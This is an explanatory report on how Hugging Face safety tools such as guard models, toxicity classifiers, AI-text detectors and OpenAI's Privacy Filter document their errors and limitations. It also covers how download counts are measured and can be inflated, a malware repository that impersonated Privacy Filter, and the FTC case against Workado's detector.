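Length is also a poor measure of a model card's quality. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and less popular models in a collection of 66,909. When popularity was measured by downloads, the popular models' cards had a median of 451 words, against 234 for the others. Popular cards also had more code examples and links. Among the top 500 models, however, Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between downloads and the number of safety-related keywords. Both findings can be true because a longer card doesn't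 necessarily contain more warnings, and the top 500 models are all popular.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, July 2026) covers 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. For each model, the researchers used an open-source tool to generate an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of the model and its documentation, and then counted the fields the tool had filled.

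The generator recorded technical limitations for 16.7% of models, a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%, and intended use for none. It recorded limitations for 49% of models that had both a linked paper and a declared data set, but for only 7% of those with neither.

### What the percentages measure

The surveys' headline figures range from 2% to 75%, largely because the researchers counted different things in different groups of models.

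| Survey | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, 2022 | Limitations section found by keywords | 17.4% |
| Rao and colleagues | 461,181 cards, 2024 | Risk-related section, including placeholder text | 14% |
| Rao and colleagues | Same cards | Actual information about risks | 2% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards, 2025 | Any treatment of safety evaluation | About 65% |
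| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded foundation models, 2026 | "Safety-specific fields" | 75.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models, 2026 | Technical limitations recorded by the generator | 16.7% |

The 75.2% figure is the easiest to misread. It is probably the share of cards that contain at least one safety keyword, since the hub's documentation describes no machine-readable field for safety and Chae and colleagues studied safety content by searching for keywords. Their list includes many ordinary words. "Capabilities" counts toward the two most common categories, information security and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, which were found in 288 and 256 of the 500 models. "Availability" counts as information security, and "environment" counts as environmental impact, even if the card describes a programming environment.

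Take two invented sentences from a classifier's card:

- "The model has strong multilingual capabilities."
- "At a threshold of 0.5, the model wrongly flagged 12% of polite comments written in dialect."

The first counts toward both categories but contains no useful warning. The second gives a deployer a threshold, an error rate and an affected group, but contains none of the keywords. A keyword search can therefore overcount useful warnings on some cards and miss them on others.

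Seven of the fields based on model cards, including intended use and training, were empty for all 97,940 models, most likely because the inventory generator doesn't transfer the relevant text. Publishers do describe intended uses, in sections that Liang and colleagues analyzed, and training was the most commonly completed section in the 2022 survey. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction rules may affect which fields appear.

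That loss still matters to anyone who relies on the inventories. If a company uses one to screen models, the people making the decision may never see a publisher's careful statement of intended use. Since publishers have already written these statements, the remedy would be to repair the inventory generator.

Filled fields can also be uninformative. Nearly every inventory had a description of the model, but only 211 (0.2%) had one with more than placeholder content. Erfan and colleagues report no similar check for the limitations field, so the 16.7% may include placeholder text. It may also omit limitations that publishers described under unusual headings. The 2022 survey found a similar figure, 17.4%, but it used a different sample and different methods, so the similarity is not evidence that documentation has stayed the same.

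### No survey isolates safety tools

None of these surveys gives separate results for safety tools. The nearest figures are Erfan and colleagues' for text classification, a task that covers toxicity classifiers and many detectors. Their four text-classification groups together contain 1,266 models. The generator recorded limitations for 455 of these (36%) and a safety-risk assessment for 160 (13%). Both shares are higher than in the whole sample, so classifiers may be better documented than most models.

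But the group also includes classifiers for sentiment, topics and other purposes. It leaves out guard models that write their verdicts as text, which belong under text generation, and OpenAI's privacy filter, which runs as a token classifier. The hub's task labels describe a model's type of output, not whether it is meant to detect harm, so researchers who wanted a sample of safety tools would have to identify them from their names and descriptions.

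The other samples are no better suited to the question. Chae and colleagues studied foundation models, so their sample offers little evidence about small toxicity classifiers. Wu and colleagues excluded repositories smaller than 300 mebibytes (about 315 megabytes), which would remove some compact detectors. Liang and colleagues list the cards of OpenAI's GPT-2 detector and Perspective API among their recommended examples, but two cards chosen as examples can't show what is typical.

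Even a complete record wouldn't establish that a safety tool works. Erfan and colleagues give ShieldGemma as an example of a model with the highest completeness score in their sample, 68.7 out of 100. Yet two versions of it missed about half of the harmful items in the comparisons by Harsh and colleagues and by Hu. The score reflects how many fields the generator filled, and a publisher can fill them without testing the model on the text a deployer will give it.

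The share of safety tools whose cards state a false positive rate is unknown, and so is the share whose cards give the threshold and test data needed to interpret it. None of the surveys checked whether the error rates on cards were correct.

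## What the cards of individual safety tools say about failure

Judging whether a warning would help a deployer requires comparing the cards themselves, because surveys that count headings and keywords can't establish this. The two tables below cover eight tools, from large companies' guard models to a classifier that one hub user uploaded.

Publishers edit their cards and other sites keep older copies, so the first table dates each one. The Llama Guard 4 entry is based on NVIDIA's model catalog, which also carries Google's *ShieldGemma Model Card*. The Prompt Guard 86M entry is based on the copy of Meta's card in Microsoft's catalog. The other five are based on the publishers' own texts: NVIDIA on its Nemotron guard, Hugging Face staff on OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, the study-help company Desklib on its AI-text detector, OpenAI (2026) on Privacy Filter, and Hritvik7654, in *guard*, on a small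 text classifier.

| Tool | Date of card | Intended use | Uses ruled out | Advice for production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | June 2026 | Filter prompts and responses, including images | None stated | Use a more complex system where defamation, elections or intellectual property matter greatly |
| Prompt Guard 86M | June 2026 | Screen prompts and outside text for attacks | None stated | Fine-tune on the application's data; add other protections |
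| ShieldGemma | January 2025 | Moderate prompts and responses | Uses that Google's policy prohibits | Follow the given prompt format |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning | January 2026 | Enforce a developer's own policy | Acting as sole decision-maker | Test on the policy and data in question |
| GPT-2 detector | July 2024 | Detect GPT-2 text; support research | Accusing students of using ChatGPT; helping people evade detection | Combine with metadata, human judgment and public education |
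| Desklib detector | July 2026 | Moderation, academic integrity, journalism | None stated | None |
| Privacy Filter | April 2026 | Find personal data to redact | Guaranteeing anonymity or compliance | Test on local data; keep human review for sensitive work |
| *guard* | September 2026 | "More information needed" | None stated | None |

None of the eight cards points to a successor, although Meta tells developers elsewhere to migrate from Prompt Guard to version 2. A model with a higher version number isn't always a replacement. Google's *ShieldGemma 2 model card*, for example, describes an image classifier, which can't replace the earlier text model.

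The second table covers errors, and its last column gives the latest date found for each card or model. For Llama Guard 4, this is the release date in NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* (2025).

| Tool | Error rates | Threshold | Languages | Named failure modes | Last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | English: recall 69%, false positives 11%. Other languages: 43% and 3% | None; verdict in words | English and 7 others | Topics needing current facts; many images; adversarial prompts | April 2025 |
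| Prompt Guard 86M | Recall 71.4–99.9%, false positives 0.4–5.3%, on five test sets | Not stated | 8 tested | Attacks designed to fool it; attacks specific to one application | July 2024 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | F1 0.69–0.83 on four test sets | "Optimal", no value | English | Wording of the policy; ambiguous language | January 2025 |
| Nemotron | F1 named, no value | None; verdict in words | Not stated | Very specific policies; harms rare in training data | January 2026 |
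| GPT-2 detector | About 95% accuracy | Not stated | English | Text from larger models; some sampling methods | By July 2024 |
| Desklib detector | None | 0.5, in sample code | English | None | Undated |
| Privacy Filter | Recall 98.0%, precision 94.0% on main benchmark | Adjustable default | Mainly English; others tested | Uncommon names, unusual credentials, broken-up text and others | April 2026 |
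| *guard* | Recall 94.75% at 1% false positives | Not stated | Not stated | "More information needed" | Undated |

No card in the table gives both an error rate and the numerical threshold that produced it. Desklib gives only a threshold, and Hritvik7654 only error rates. Google reports "optimal F1", the F1 score at whichever threshold worked best on each test set. A deployer has to choose one threshold before seeing the data, so they can't expect the best score on every set.

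Publishing the threshold takes little effort. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M GEOInjection*, a small model on Hugging Face derived from Prompt Guard 2, comes with a separate machine-readable file that gives a threshold of 0.9808, chosen to keep the false positive rate at or below 2% on development data. The publisher warns that the rate may be higher on other data, and that users must cut long texts from the beginning to detect attacks at the end of a document.

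### Specific and generic warnings

Some warnings are so general that another publisher could paste them into a different card unchanged. NVIDIA says its Nemotron model can produce false positives or false negatives, "as with any safety model", and Google begins by saying that the usual limitations of large language models apply to ShieldGemma. Neither warning helps a deployer choose a tool or decide what to test.

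The same two cards also contain warnings that a deployer can act on. Google says ShieldGemma is highly sensitive to the wording of the safety policy, so a deployer should try several wordings before settling on one. NVIDIA says Nemotron may miss types of harassment, threats or hate speech that were rare in its training data. For Llama Guard 4, Meta warns that judging defamation, intellectual property and elections can require current facts, so a company building a chatbot for voters would know that it needs another check.

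Privacy Filter has the most specific warnings of the eight. OpenAI warns that the filter may miss uncommon names, initials, and passwords split up by surrounding code, and may wrongly redact hashes and sample credentials. The full card, a 21-page document outside the hub, adds test results. In one test, OpenAI gave the filter short synthetic English examples containing personal data. Some had a clue just before the data, such as "This is my home landline number:", and others had none.

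| Type of data | Recall with a clue just before | Recall with no clue |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 100% | 96.2% |
| Account numbers | 100% | 79.7% |
| Phone numbers | 91.9% | 31.8% |
| Private dates | 89.4% | 22.0% |
| Passwords and other secrets | 70.8% | 36.1% |
| Addresses and locations | 41.4% | 21.4% |

Addresses were the weakest category with or without a clue, but OpenAI's written list of failure modes doesn't include missed addresses. A hospital that wanted to strip patients' addresses from its records would have to find this table near the end of the document to learn that it should test addresses first. It shouldn't assume that the filter will miss 59% of real addresses, because the examples are artificial and the filter did far better on the main benchmark.

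Other results in the card would also be hard to guess from its prose. When the clue came first, recall ranged from 71.5% to 82.1% in eleven other languages. When OpenAI spelled out data in the phonetic alphabet, precision fell to 27.3%, partly because words such as "Charlie" and "Oscar" look like names. The card also lists overall recall as 86.3% in one table and 95.6% in another for what appear to be the same 1,181 English examples, without explaining the difference.

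Most developers will probably see the shorter README on the hub, which has no error figures. A copy of the README from August 2026, which another user had uploaded with the OpenAI model, lists the failure modes and links to the full card. It leaves out OpenAI's list of misuses, which includes relying on the default settings without checking them on one's own data. The README warns more explicitly about "protected-group naming patterns", where the full card has only "naming patterns".

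The README also didn't name the data behind the headline score. Ai4Privacy, which publishes the main benchmark, asked OpenAI in *Add data attribution section for AI transparency* to list the benchmark in the card's machine-readable fields. OpenAI had already credited the benchmark in its announcement, but a developer who arrived through the hub wouldn't have seen that.

### Strong scores above weak caveats

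Desklib opens its card by saying that its detector "currently leads" RAID, a benchmark for detectors of AI-written text. It later says the detector had the top performance "at the time of submission" but doesn't give the date, so readers in July 2026 couldn't tell whether the detector still led. Desklib recommends the detector for academic integrity, but the card has no false positive rate or limitations section. The detector was downloaded 23,451 times in the preceding month.

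Desklib's sample code cuts every text to 768 tokens, which is a few pages at most, and Desklib doesn't mention this limitation. Anyone who runs the code on a long essay will get a score for only the opening, with no notice that the rest was ignored. Hugging Face also displays its own automatic instructions, which load the model differently from Desklib's code. The card doesn't include information on whether both methods give the same scores.

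Better warnings don't require a large organization. In the August 2026 card for *ai-text-detector-modernbert*, the hub user rasbt warns that short or partly AI-assisted text may be harder to classify, that performance may change with new generators, subjects, languages and ways of editing, and that the score shouldn't be treated as definitive evidence of who wrote a text. A teacher reading both cards would learn much more from this one about the risk of a false accusation.

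Some publishers praise a tool and admit its limits in the same sentence. As of March 2026, the limitations section of WildGuard's Hugging Face card begins, "Though it shows state-of-the-art accuracy, WildGuard will sometimes make incorrect judgments." "Sometimes" could describe an error rate of 1% or 79%, and Mozilla.ai has measured false positive rates close to both.

NVIDIA states near the top of its catalog pages for Llama Guard 4, ShieldGemma and Nemotron that each model is ready for commercial use. A reader could easily mistake this for a test result, but it may refer mainly to licensing. The line is probably part of NVIDIA's template, since the models come from three different developers.

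The test results for Llama Guard 4, much further down the same page, are less encouraging. On Meta's own test set, the model caught 43% of violations in seven languages other than English. Meta presents the figures as evidence that Llama Guard 4 matches or exceeds its predecessor, although recall in those languages fell by two percentage points. The limitations section mentions only that training data might limit the model's multilingual capabilities. Meta deserves credit for publishing the number, but a deployer who reads only the prose won't learn how large the problem is.

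Nemotron's card, by contrast, is cautiously worded but has no numbers. Under "Performance Metrics", NVIDIA lists F1 score, speed and "reasoning efficiency" without giving values. In the field for a bias metric, NVIDIA says it did not explicitly measure one, and in another field it says the model met its quality standards. These fields are all filled in, so a survey that counted filled fields would score the card highly.

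OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter gives an F1 score of 96% on the main benchmark, and 97.43% after corrections to the benchmark's labels. OpenAI describes how it corrected the labels only in the full card. It had a reasoning model review data that the filter had flagged and the benchmark hadn't labeled. The reasoning model classified about 10,000 of these flags as correct, and human reviewers agreed with all 100 that they checked. OpenAI tried the same review on labeled data that the filter had missed, but dropped it because reviewers agreed only 85% of the time.

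The corrections from this review could therefore reclassify apparent false alarms as valid detections, but they couldn't reveal new misses. That explains why precision rose from 94.0% to 96.8% while recall barely moved. The correction may well be fair, since the flags seem to have been right. To its credit, OpenAI also reported the filter's much lower score on specialized text in the same part of the announcement.

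### Cards that training software fills in

Hritvik7654's *guard* has an automatically generated card, which the hub tags "Generated from Trainer" after the training program in Hugging Face's Transformers library. The program fills in details such as scores and training settings and leaves other sections for the publisher to complete. In September 2026, the sections for the model's description, intended uses and limitations, and data still read "More information needed".

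The card reports excellent scores but doesn't state what counts as positive, so the model might look for toxic comments, prompt injection or something else. The card gives an AUROC of 0.9975, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example will score higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It also gives a recall of 94.75% at a false positive rate of 1%, a more useful figure than Desklib, NVIDIA or Google provides. It calls the training data "the None dataset", presumably because the program that generated the card had no name to insert.

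AUROC can also mislead deployers. In the card's training log, AUROC rose from 0.9752 to 0.9844 between the first and second measurements, while recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 77.5% to 75.4%. Someone choosing between the two versions by AUROC would have picked the one that caught less at that false positive rate.

*Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M-vi*, a Vietnamese version of Prompt Guard 2 on Hugging Face, has a similar card. It displays raw program output and lists the same accuracy, 0.9932935916542474, for the validation data, which developers use during training, and for separate test data. Precision, recall and F1 also match to the last digit. The reported running time and speed imply that the validation set had about 1,342 texts, and the scores correspond to one false alarm and eight misses.

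The matching scores could be a coincidence, since two sets of the same size can produce the same counts, and the card gives a different loss for each. But the publisher may also have copied results from one set to the other. A person writing up the scores would probably have noticed the match and explained it.

*guard* had only 25 downloads in the month before, so its card could have misled few people. The template affects far more, since Rao and colleagues found placeholder text in most of the risk sections they collected. Automatic scores are worth keeping because many small uploads would otherwise have no results. But the program fills in the flattering results and leaves the risk section to a publisher who may never complete it.

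### The GPT-2 detector after GPT-2

OpenAI's 2019 detector was built to detect text from GPT-2, which newer models have since replaced. The detector is still easy to load, and its name, *roberta-base-openai-detector*, doesn't mention GPT-2. According to Hugging Face's *openai community*, Hugging Face staff maintain the hub account that hosts it. They describe the account's models as "historical", but the detector's card doesn't use that word for the detector.

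On the card, Hugging Face's staff base their warning about accusing students on the risk that the detector "might give inaccurate results" on writing by ChatGPT, a later model. They also report that OpenAI found text from larger models harder to classify and expected detection to become more difficult as models grow. According to OpenAI, training a detector on the output of larger models can help.

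These statements are helpful, but none includes an error rate for any model after GPT-2, so a user can't learn whether the detector misses a tenth of ChatGPT's writing or nearly all of it. The warning also covers only accusations of academic misconduct, so a company that wants to remove AI-written product reviews might conclude that it doesn't apply.

The warning is also easy to overlook, because it appears under "Direct Use", after a sentence on what the detector can do. The "Misuse and Out-of-scope Use" section covers hostile environments and attempts to evade detection, but not ChatGPT. The bias section warns that GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the model the detector is built on, can produce disturbing stereotypes. That would matter for a model that writes text, but the detector returns only a label and a score. The card doesn't discuss whether the detector wrongly flags some groups of human writers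 more often than others.

A code example at the bottom of the card undercuts much of this caution. It gives the detector the text "Hello world! Is this content AI-generated?" and shows the output "Real", with a score of 0.80. The question suggests that the detector works on AI-written text in general. The text is also only a few words long, whereas OpenAI measured the 95% accuracy on samples of 510 tokens.

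Hugging Face's staff have edited the card since writing it, so someone could still correct these points. A file list for OpenAI's detector shows that the latest recorded edit added a link to a research paper. The card for a larger version of the detector had 9.19 kilobytes of text when new, according to Hugging Face's *roberta-large-openai-detector*, and 9.23 kilobytes in a later Hugging Face listing, after a similar link was added. The ChatGPT warning takes up about 250 bytes, several times the growth, so unless the original card included it, users of the larger detector never received it.

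### What catalogs and wrapper libraries leave out

Many developers find a tool through a company's catalog or a software library and may never open the original card. In October 2026, Microsoft's catalog listed OpenAI's GPT-2 detector as version 15, with the status "Generally available". The description keeps the statement that the detector is for GPT-2 text. It also describes OpenAI's accuracy test but leaves out the result.

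Microsoft's entry has no warning about ChatGPT or student misconduct, and it omits OpenAI's view that the detector isn't accurate enough to use alone. The entry closely paraphrases the original card's training and testing sections, so whoever shortened the card probably didn't mean to hide anything. "Generally available" is a stage in a product's release, but a customer who sees no limitations listed beside it may read it as an endorsement.

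A catalog for the data-processing library Spark NLP omits even more information. Spark NLP's *English openai_community_roberta_large_openai_detector_pipeline pipeline RoBertaForSequenceClassification from luciayn* (2025) offers the larger GPT-2 detector. Its description advertises "scalability and production-readiness" but doesn't state the model's purpose or mention GPT-2. It also credits the original training to the user luciayn instead of OpenAI.

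Copying the whole card avoids such losses. Microsoft did this for Prompt Guard 86M, and in June 2026 its entry still had the limitations Meta listed and all five sets of test results. The results included recall of 99.9% on jailbreaks (attempts to override a model's safety rules) like those in the training data, but 71.4% on instructions hidden in documents from other sources. NVIDIA's copies of the Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma cards also keep the limitations sections.

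A full copy can still go out of date. Microsoft's entry for Prompt Guard was last updated in July 2024 and doesn't mention version 2 or Meta's later finding that the old model missed most attacks at a low false positive rate. Microsoft's summary panel lists one language, while Meta's text on the same page lists eight.

The pages for any-guardrail, Mozilla.ai's library for guard models, link to the original cards but don't reproduce the limitations publishers list there. As of November 2026, the *Prompt Guard 2* page omits Meta's advice to split texts longer than 512 tokens. A developer who read only that page might send the model a long document without knowing that it can't process the whole text at once.

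Mozilla.ai adds test results that many publishers don't provide. It runs the tools through the same testing software and reports the results even when they are poor. Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.3% of the attacks in one collection but had an F1 score of only 0.24 on another. *DuoGuard*, from August 2026, gives a default threshold of 0.5, which Mozilla.ai took from the model's card, and F1 scores ranging from 0.88 on one safety benchmark to 0.31 on a toxicity benchmark. The gap between those scores is a reason not to assume that one threshold suits every use.

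Mozilla.ai also marks scores that may be inflated because the tool was trained on related data. For *WildGuard*, it marks the F1 score of 0.96 on WildGuardMix, the collection that supplied the model's training data. The model scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on three other collections. Such detail is more useful to a deployer than a general remark that the model makes mistakes.

The pages don't give sample sizes. WildGuard's false positive rate of 78.9% comes from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts. All three tools' rates on it are multiples of 1/95, so Mozilla.ai probably used 95 prompts or a multiple of 95. With 95 prompts, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. WildGuard would still have a serious problem with harmless prompts, but small differences between tools could be due to chance.

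A library can also keep its users on an older model. Mozilla.ai's page *Llama Guard* covers version 3. According to the page, the library deliberately doesn't support version 4, which needs image-processing software that the library doesn't include, so developers who want version 4 know to look elsewhere.

Copies of Privacy Filter have preserved its warnings better than copies of the GPT-2 detector have. In June 2026 the hosting company Friendli displayed OpenAI's README with its failure modes and recommendations intact. The copy that another hub user uploaded also kept them, along with the line "Shared by: OpenAI", although OpenAI had not uploaded that repository. Complete and accurate warnings therefore don't prove that the files beside them came from the original publisher.

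## What download counts and rankings measure

A developer who can't judge a tool from its card can still look at measures of its popularity. Hugging Face shows how often a model was downloaded in the past 30 days and how many users have "liked" it, and visitors can sort models by either figure. The download figure counts requests to a server, and a single program can send thousands of them, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean that many people have tried the tool and kept it.

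### How Hugging Face counts a download

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub counts only requests for certain "query files", by default the configuration file `config.json`. A repository can contain dozens of files, so counting every transfer would exaggerate a model's use.

When a developer loads OpenAI's privacy filter, the library requests several files. By default, Hugging Face counts the request for the configuration file as one download and does not count the request for the far larger weights file. Hugging Face counts downloads on its own servers, and the developer's computer sends no extra information.

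The download count includes both GET and HEAD requests. A GET request fetches a file, while a HEAD request fetches only details about the file, such as its size. Programs often send HEAD requests to check whether a saved copy is still current, so the count can rise even when nobody downloads anything.

The hub counts downloads differently for some libraries and file formats. For the NeMo library, it counts every file ending in `.nemo`. For GGUF, a format in which publishers often offer several compressed versions of a model, it counts every file separately, so someone who copies a whole repository with ten GGUF files adds ten downloads. For Diffusers, an image-generation library, it counts requests for an index file or for weight files in the repository's top folder.

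According to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, all files that one IP address fetches from a dataset within five minutes count as one download. The rules for models include no such grouping.

The basic method seems not to have changed since 2024. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* described the same rules in July 2026. But anyone can propose a new query file for a library, so a sudden change in one tool's count may only reflect a new rule.

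Download counts can also be wrong. In the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, a publisher reported that two models had shown no downloads since July. The count appeared once the publisher removed a tag from the models' pages. In June 2026, all-time totals, which should only rise, began to fall. One language model's total fell by 1.7 million, or 8.6%, in five days. In *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a Hugging Face employee called this a known issue that the team was working on.

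### A test and a product

Suppose a software team's automated test reloads a toxicity classifier 200 times a day, and each reload counts as one download. A company builds the same classifier into a forum with five million members, but it downloads the files once and keeps its own copy. A student tries the classifier twice.

| User | Downloads, first month | Downloads, second month | People whose comments it screens |
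|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Forum | 1 | 0 | 5,000,000 |
| Student | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The classifier's page would show 6,003 downloads after the first month, only one of them from the forum. The count wouldn't change if the forum stopped using the classifier, but it would fall to almost nothing if the team switched off its test, even though forum members would lose no protection.

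Automated software tests add to download counts. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose tests download OPT-125M, a small model with little real use. Hugging Face's own services have also added to counts. In *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, the user jodiak asked why an unused private model had 11 downloads. The reply was that Hugging Face's hosted service counted as a downloader when it loaded the model.

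Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used internal data to count at most one download per user per day. This limit would cut the test's 6,000 monthly downloads to 30 if they all came from one user. The five-minute rule for datasets wouldn't remove any of them if the test ran at regular intervals, because they would be about seven minutes apart.

Under the stricter count, 851,000 models had 2.2 billion downloads in total between June 2020 and August 2025. According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026), a single small text model had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026. Use of the hub has grown, but repeated requests probably account for much of the difference.

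Longpre and colleagues also found that models from before 2023 had a disproportionate share of raw downloads, which they attribute to outdated software that keeps loading them. They therefore excluded downloads made more than a year after a model's creation from some of their analyses. That is reasonable for measuring popularity, but it would leave out some of the safety-tool users who most need a warning. For example, a forgotten script may still be using OpenAI's 2019 detector to flag people's writing.

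Undercounts are harder to correct than overcounts. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) note that a large deployment can count as one download if it runs from a local copy, and that cloud services may also keep copies. They add that bots and automated tests inflate download totals, especially for small models. Many toxicity classifiers and detectors are in this group.

### Missing information about users

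The public download count doesn't show who downloaded a tool, what they use it for or which revision they have. A publisher that finds a fault in one revision needs all three to work out whom to warn and how urgently. The requests behind the count may not come from people. Hugging Face reports that coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, have sent the hub tens of millions of requests.

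Publishers can pay for more detail. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a paid service that gives daily download counts for each repository, including repeat downloads by the same user. Customers on the most expensive plan can also buy a log that records each request's time, type and country, the program that sent it, and a scrambled version of the user's ID or internet address.

A publisher could use this log to separate GET requests from HEAD requests and estimate the number of distinct users. But the log doesn't record which revision was requested or for what purpose, and the publisher can't trace a scrambled ID back to a person to contact.

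Companies that use models have a similar problem. Hugging Face offers organizations a report on how much data each member has downloaded, but it doesn't record which repositories, revisions or files the data came from. A security team couldn't use it to find out which colleagues had installed a faulty detector.

### The fake Privacy Filter

In May 2026, attackers used a copied model card and inflated popularity figures to pass off malware as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a safety tool released the month before. On May 7, the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attackers copied OpenAI's card almost word for word and added an instruction to run a program. On Windows, that program installed software that stole passwords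 and other private data.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first and last name followed by three digits. HiddenLayer concluded that the figures were "almost certainly artificially inflated." Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

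The evidence that the likes were faked is stronger than the evidence for the downloads, because HiddenLayer doesn't explain how the attackers raised the download count. But the counting rules would have made raising it easy. One computer could have done it by sending an average of about four requests a second for 18 hours.

Some readers treated the download count as a count of computers. TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* reported that the attackers had distributed malware to more than 240,000 computers. The number of infected computers is unknown. Only people who ran the program on Windows were at risk, and many of the counted requests may have come from the attackers themselves.

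It is also unclear how much the likes and downloads each contributed to the ranking. When a user of Hugging Face's forum asked *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, the only reply was another user's guess that the criteria weren't public. A developer who wanted the real filter would have done better to check that the repository belonged to OpenAI's account than to rely on the ranking.

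### What popular models have in common

Popularity figures may have little to do with accuracy, even when nobody manipulates them. Wu and colleagues started from almost 2.7 million public models in February 2026 and removed recent models, small repositories and those with fewer than two likes, which left 66,909 models. They then compared the most popular 10% with the least popular 80%, once by downloads and once by likes.

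The researchers examined 31 features of each repository. One was whether the machine-readable fields reported any test results, but none was an error rate. Reporting test results made at most a negligible difference by either measure of popularity. The clearest differences were in documentation, such as the longer cards and additional code examples described earlier, and even these were small by the study's statistical standards.

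Wu and colleagues then trained a program to predict popularity from the features, and the most useful feature was the length of the card's text. When popularity was measured by downloads, 61% of the models the program predicted to be popular were popular, but it found only 44% of the popular models. The study can't show whether long cards attract users or whether publishers write more about models they expect to succeed.

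Repositories with configuration information were somewhat more common among the most-downloaded models, while the difference by likes was negligible. Wu and colleagues suggest that configuration files make models easier for software to load. The counting method may also explain part of the association with downloads, because the hub counts requests for `config.json` by default, and a repository without that file may record fewer downloads for the same amount of use.

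In the study, researchers read 18 cards of popular models and found something about intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. They didn't read a matching sample from unpopular models, so the study didn't measure whether popular models' cards warn users better. Chae and colleagues found that popularity doesn't predict the depth of documentation among the most-downloaded foundation models.

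Likes and downloads often rank models differently. The correlation between the two was only 0.36 in Wu and colleagues' data, and theCUBE Research reports that just one model appeared in both the top 25 by downloads and the top 25 by likes in 2026. Likes tend to follow major launches, while downloads go mostly to older, smaller models already built into software. An earlier study, *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024), found that the number of Hugging Face apps using a model correlated more strongly with its likes (0.66) than with its downloads (0.29). However, apps hosted on the hub are often public demonstrations, so likes may be a worse guide to how much companies use a model internally.

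### What the counts are good for

Lambert and Brand defend download counts as a rough measure of adoption because all the other usage data they could get correlated strongly with downloads and showed the same trends. This is good evidence for broad comparisons, such as the rise of Chinese language models, but weaker evidence for ranking individual publishers. Alibaba's Qwen models have the most downloads, but DeepSeek leads on OpenRouter, which measures how much text its customers process with each model. Lambert and Brand also left out models that don't generate text, so their result doesn't cover most toxicity classifiers and detectors.

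Download counts can still help a hub decide where to look first. Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 models, each among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week, accounted for 49.6% of downloads. Hugging Face (2026) gives the same percentage for the top 200 models overall, which is probably a misreading of this result. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (October 2025) attributes about 80% of all downloads to 50 accounts. Hub staff could therefore check the safety tools behind a large share of downloads by starting with a short list of publishers.

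A retraction notice on a heavily downloaded model's page would probably reach more people than one on an obscure page, but it would still miss some people who load the model through code. A low download count wouldn't justify leaving a faulty tool unlabeled, since one of those few downloads might be by a forum with five million members.

Popularity may also help to expose faults. HiddenLayer found the fake Privacy Filter within a day of its rise up the trending list. During the same investigation, it found six less prominent repositories with nearly identical malicious code, which another account had uploaded 13 days earlier. The fake filter's prominence may be why HiddenLayer noticed it first, although HiddenLayer doesn't say what drew its attention.

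A safety tool's ordinary errors are harder for users to notice than malware. When a classifier misses a threat, it returns the same answer it gives for a harmless comment. Thousands of users could have the same problem without knowing it until someone tests the tool on labeled examples. Meta's first Prompt Guard has more than four million recorded downloads, but the evidence of how many attacks it missed came from Meta's tests of the model's replacement.

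## Whether warnings keep unsuitable tools out of products

The best-documented test of whether warnings change what developers do involves an AI-text detector sold by Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, took action against the company in 2025. Workado sold the detector mainly for checking marketing copy, and it ran on a model from Hugging Face called *roberta-academic-detector*.

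### An academic detector for marketing copy

Workado advertised that its detector could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether a text was written by a person or by a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Bard. It also claimed that the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis, and Workado had not trained or fine-tuned it. The students had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

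The students tested their model on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture, and published the results. On non-academic text, its best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of AI-written samples. The FTC alleges that Workado based its claim solely on the academic results and did not test the model on the kinds of text its customers submitted.

Workado could have run a basic test of the detector at almost no cost. It also sold tools for writing marketing copy with AI, so it could easily have produced 20 AI-written samples and checked how many the detector caught. At a recall of 53.2%, the detector would have missed about nine. If it had really caught 98.3% of AI-written text, the chance of three or more misses would have been about 0.5%.

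Workado may also have used the model on shorter passages than it was trained on. The students trained it on abstracts, but Workado's website colored each sentence red, orange or green according to how likely it was to be AI-written. If Workado fed the model single sentences, the published scores would not have applied even to academic writing. Workado's advertising presented false alarms as a strength, saying the detector "will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic."

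| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | Workado's detector is available by this date |
| May 7, 2023 | The students create the model's repository |
| September 2023 | Workado adds a subscription at $49 a month |
| October 3, 2023 | Workado's website advertises 98.3% accuracy |
| June 21, 2024 | The advertised claims end, on or about this date |
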